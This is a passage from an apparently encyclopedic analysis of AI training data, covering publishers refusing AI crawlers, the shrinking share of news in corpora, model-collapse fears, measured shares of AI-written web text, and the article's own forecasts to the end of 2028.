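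Other text is also replacing web pages in training data. Web and question-answering text makes up about a quarter of the training data that *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes, measured by file size. Most of the rest is mathematics, code, reasoning and rewritten text. These proportions suggest that running out of human text would change what models learn from before it stopped progress, although file sizes do not show how often the model trained on each part. In 2022 the Epoch team estimated a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040, and that forecast has not yet been resolved.

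### Whether refusals would bias and age the data

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues extrapolated their robots.txt counts to April 2025. They predicted that by then, sites holding another 2% to 4% of all tokens in three public corpora would fully refuse at least one AI organization. For the largest sources, they predicted another 7% to 11%.

Nobody appears to have repeated the team's count by tokens, so these forecasts have not been checked. They may have been too high for news, because the team projected from a sudden jump in mid-2023 and news sites' refusals of GPTBot then levelled off. Many of those sites later refused more crawlers, but this measure counts each site only once, however many crawlers it refuses.

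Longpre and colleagues also warned that if crawlers respected refusals, training data would become less diverse and less fresh, with less news and more text from companies and shops. Common Crawl has mostly respected refusals, and the prediction about news has partly come true. In FineWeb, the share of text from highly factual news outlets fell by almost half between 2020 and 2025, although refusals may not be the only cause.

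The warning that training data would become outdated is wrong for corpora in general but plausible for sites that refuse crawlers. *Motif 3* (2026), an August report on a new model, describes training data collected up to March of the same year. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes replacing older English web text with more recent snapshots. However, a recent snapshot can still lack recent journalism.

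*Web Data Diminishes* describes a fear that only wealthy developers would soon be able to afford timely, high-quality web text. This has come true for some licensed journalism, but not for the web in general, because smaller developers still train on recent Common Crawl snapshots.

### Whether AI-written text would degrade models

Warnings of model collapse in 2023 and 2024 rarely included a date. In 2025, Axios summarised the popular version as the claim that AI text could overwhelm human text online and cause language models to collapse.

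If this forecast meant that models would be worse by 2026, it was wrong. *DeepSeek-V4* compares three DeepSeek models before post-training, when the effect of the pretraining data should be easiest to see.

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (facts recalled from training) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
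| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 83.3 | 82.8 | 85.6 |

V4-Pro's gains could come mostly from its size. V4-Flash is more informative because it scored higher than V3.2 on two of the three tests despite being less than half its size. Better design and training methods probably helped, so the scores do not show that its web text was better, but they do not fit a general decline.

However, developers never trained indiscriminately on AI text, which is the condition for collapse. They kept their old human text, and DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced and templated web pages specifically to reduce the risk of collapse. The A.X K2 team added synthetic text on purpose, but generated it with stronger models than before rather than collecting whatever AI text a crawler found. The improvement since 2023 is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if developers stopped taking such care, and it doesn't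 settle the narrower prediction that models will lose rare facts.

### How much of the web AI would write

*Facing Reality*, a 2022 report by the EU police agency Europol, cited experts who estimated that "as much as 90%" of online content might be synthetic by 2026. For text, the share is far lower. In July 2026, Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing on 10% of English pages, and even among new articles, Graphite put the share at 49.9% in the first quarter of that year. The forecast was unconditional, so for text it failed. But it also covered images and video, which these studies did not count, and "as much as" makes 90% more a ceiling than a central estimate.

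Extending the early trend would also have produced a wrong forecast. By Graphite's count, AI wrote 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. Another 12 points a year would have brought the share to about 64% by early 2026, but the share stayed near 50% from early 2025. Graphite suspects it levelled off because publishers found that AI-written articles did badly in search results.

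The plateau may partly reflect how people now write. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argues that 50% could be too low because people and AI often write together, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) makes a similar point. Graphite did not test how well its detectors recognise AI drafts that people have rewritten. If more writers now edit what a chatbot gives them, the measured share could level off while the use of AI keeps growing.

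Even if AI's share of new articles levelled off, its share of the whole web would still rise as long as AI wrote a larger share of new pages than of existing ones.

### Why better models do not show that refusals are harmless

Models improved rapidly between 2024 and 2026, while more publishers refused crawlers. The refusals could still have done harm, because the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways. If pretraining compute grew fourfold a year, it grew 16-fold in two years. Developers also improved their filters, added text on mathematics and programming, and changed their post-training. If refusals lowered a model's test score by three points and everything else raised it by 20, the score would still rise by 17.

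The tests are also poorly suited to finding the damage, since few cover facts found only in newspapers that block crawlers. V4-Pro still failed about 45% of the short factual questions in its report, and nobody knows how many of those failures involve pages that crawlers could not collect. Web search can hide such gaps in a chatbot's knowledge as long as the sites still admit search crawlers.

The harm may also take time to appear, because the gap in a corpus grows each year as more events are reported only by sites that refuse crawlers. The matched comparison by Fan and colleagues is better evidence than the general progress of models, but it could not measure that gap either.

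### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The forecasts below are this reference's own. Each range should contain the true value about four times in five, an estimate based on judgement rather than a statistical model.

| Quantity | Latest value | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers in IPTC's count that refuse AI training or any AI crawler | About 50% | 50–70% |
| FineWeb tokens from highly factual news outlets | 0.26% (2025) | 0.15–0.30% |
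| Agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023 | More than 50 | 80–150 |
| Popular sites that send different text when a browser asks for Markdown | 6.2% | 8–25% |
| Change since mid-2022 in how well new Etsy listings predict an AI agent's choice | +0.12 bits | +0.05 to +0.20 bits |
| English pages with signs of AI writing, by Pew's method | 10% | 15–36% |

Refusals of AI crawlers will probably grow slowly because default refusals are spreading, even though refusals of GPTBot have levelled off. If the share of highly factual outlets that refuse rose from 55% to 70%, their share of FineWeb would fall by about a third, to 0.17%. Google plans to support the shared opt-out token in early 2027, which could push refusals above or below this forecast. An easy setting in website software might raise them above 70%, but publishers who want to stay in Gemini's answers may avoid the token.

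A change in Google's crawler would matter even more. Weiss and colleagues write that Cloudflare wants to cut mixed-purpose bots' share of crawler activity from over a third to zero by mid-2027. That share will probably still be above 20% then, unless Google separates its search crawler from its AI crawler or Cloudflare changes its categories. If Google did separate them, publishers could refuse AI use without risking their place in search results, and many more probably would.

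AI developers have signed more than 50 agreements to pay for content in about three and a half years, or roughly 14 a year. At that pace, the total would reach about 85 by the end of 2028. The upper end of the forecast range allows for the pace to almost triple. A final US court ruling that training requires permission could push the total well beyond 150, while a ruling that it does not would leave developers with less reason to pay for anything except retrieval. The count will become less useful if collective licences spread, because one agreement could cover hundreds of publishers.

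**Machine copies.** This forecast has the weakest basis because there is only one measurement, from Chen and colleagues' test in October 2026. The expected rise is based on a comparison with llms.txt, which spread mainly because website builders and plugins generated it automatically. These tools could also generate Markdown copies. The range would be too low if training crawlers began requesting Markdown by default, and probably too high if they began comparing each copy with the ordinary page and discarding copies that differ.

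**Persuasive pages.** On Etsy, the measure has stayed between 0.05 and 0.12 bits above its mid-2022 level in every half-year since ChatGPT's release, and it has not climbed steadily. The range allows for some growth as more people shop through agents. The past trend would no longer be a good guide to the future if Etsy started writing listings for its sellers, or if agents started reading prices and sizes from a database instead of the description.

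Pew's figures allow a simple projection for AI-written text. It starts at 10% in July 2026 and runs about 2.4 years, to the end of 2028. The growth rate comes from Pew's half-yearly averages for .com pages, which make up about three fifths of its sample. Those averages were 1.63% in early 2023, 5.48% in early 2025 and 9.35% in early 2026.

- In the low case, growth returns to its pace between 2023 and 2025. The share rose by 3.85 points in two years, or 1.9 points a year, and 10 + 2.4 × 1.9 is about 15%.
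- In the middle case, growth continues at its latest pace of 3.9 points a year, and 10 + 2.4 × 3.9 is about 19%.
- In the high case, the share keeps growing by the same proportion. It multiplied by 1.71 in the latest year, and 10 × 1.71^2.4 is about 36%.

A result near the middle case is more likely than one near the top, because 36% is about the share that Pew found among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The share among all pages could reach that level only if most older pages disappeared from the crawl or AI wrote a much larger share of new ones. AI's share of new pages could grow that much if website builders began filling their customers' pages with AI text by default.

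The projection applies only to Pew's method, since Visokay and colleagues got a much higher figure from the same archive and detector. It would fail if the detector missed text from newer models. The measured share could then fall while the real share rose, so anyone checking this forecast in 2028 should first test the detector on text from that year's models.
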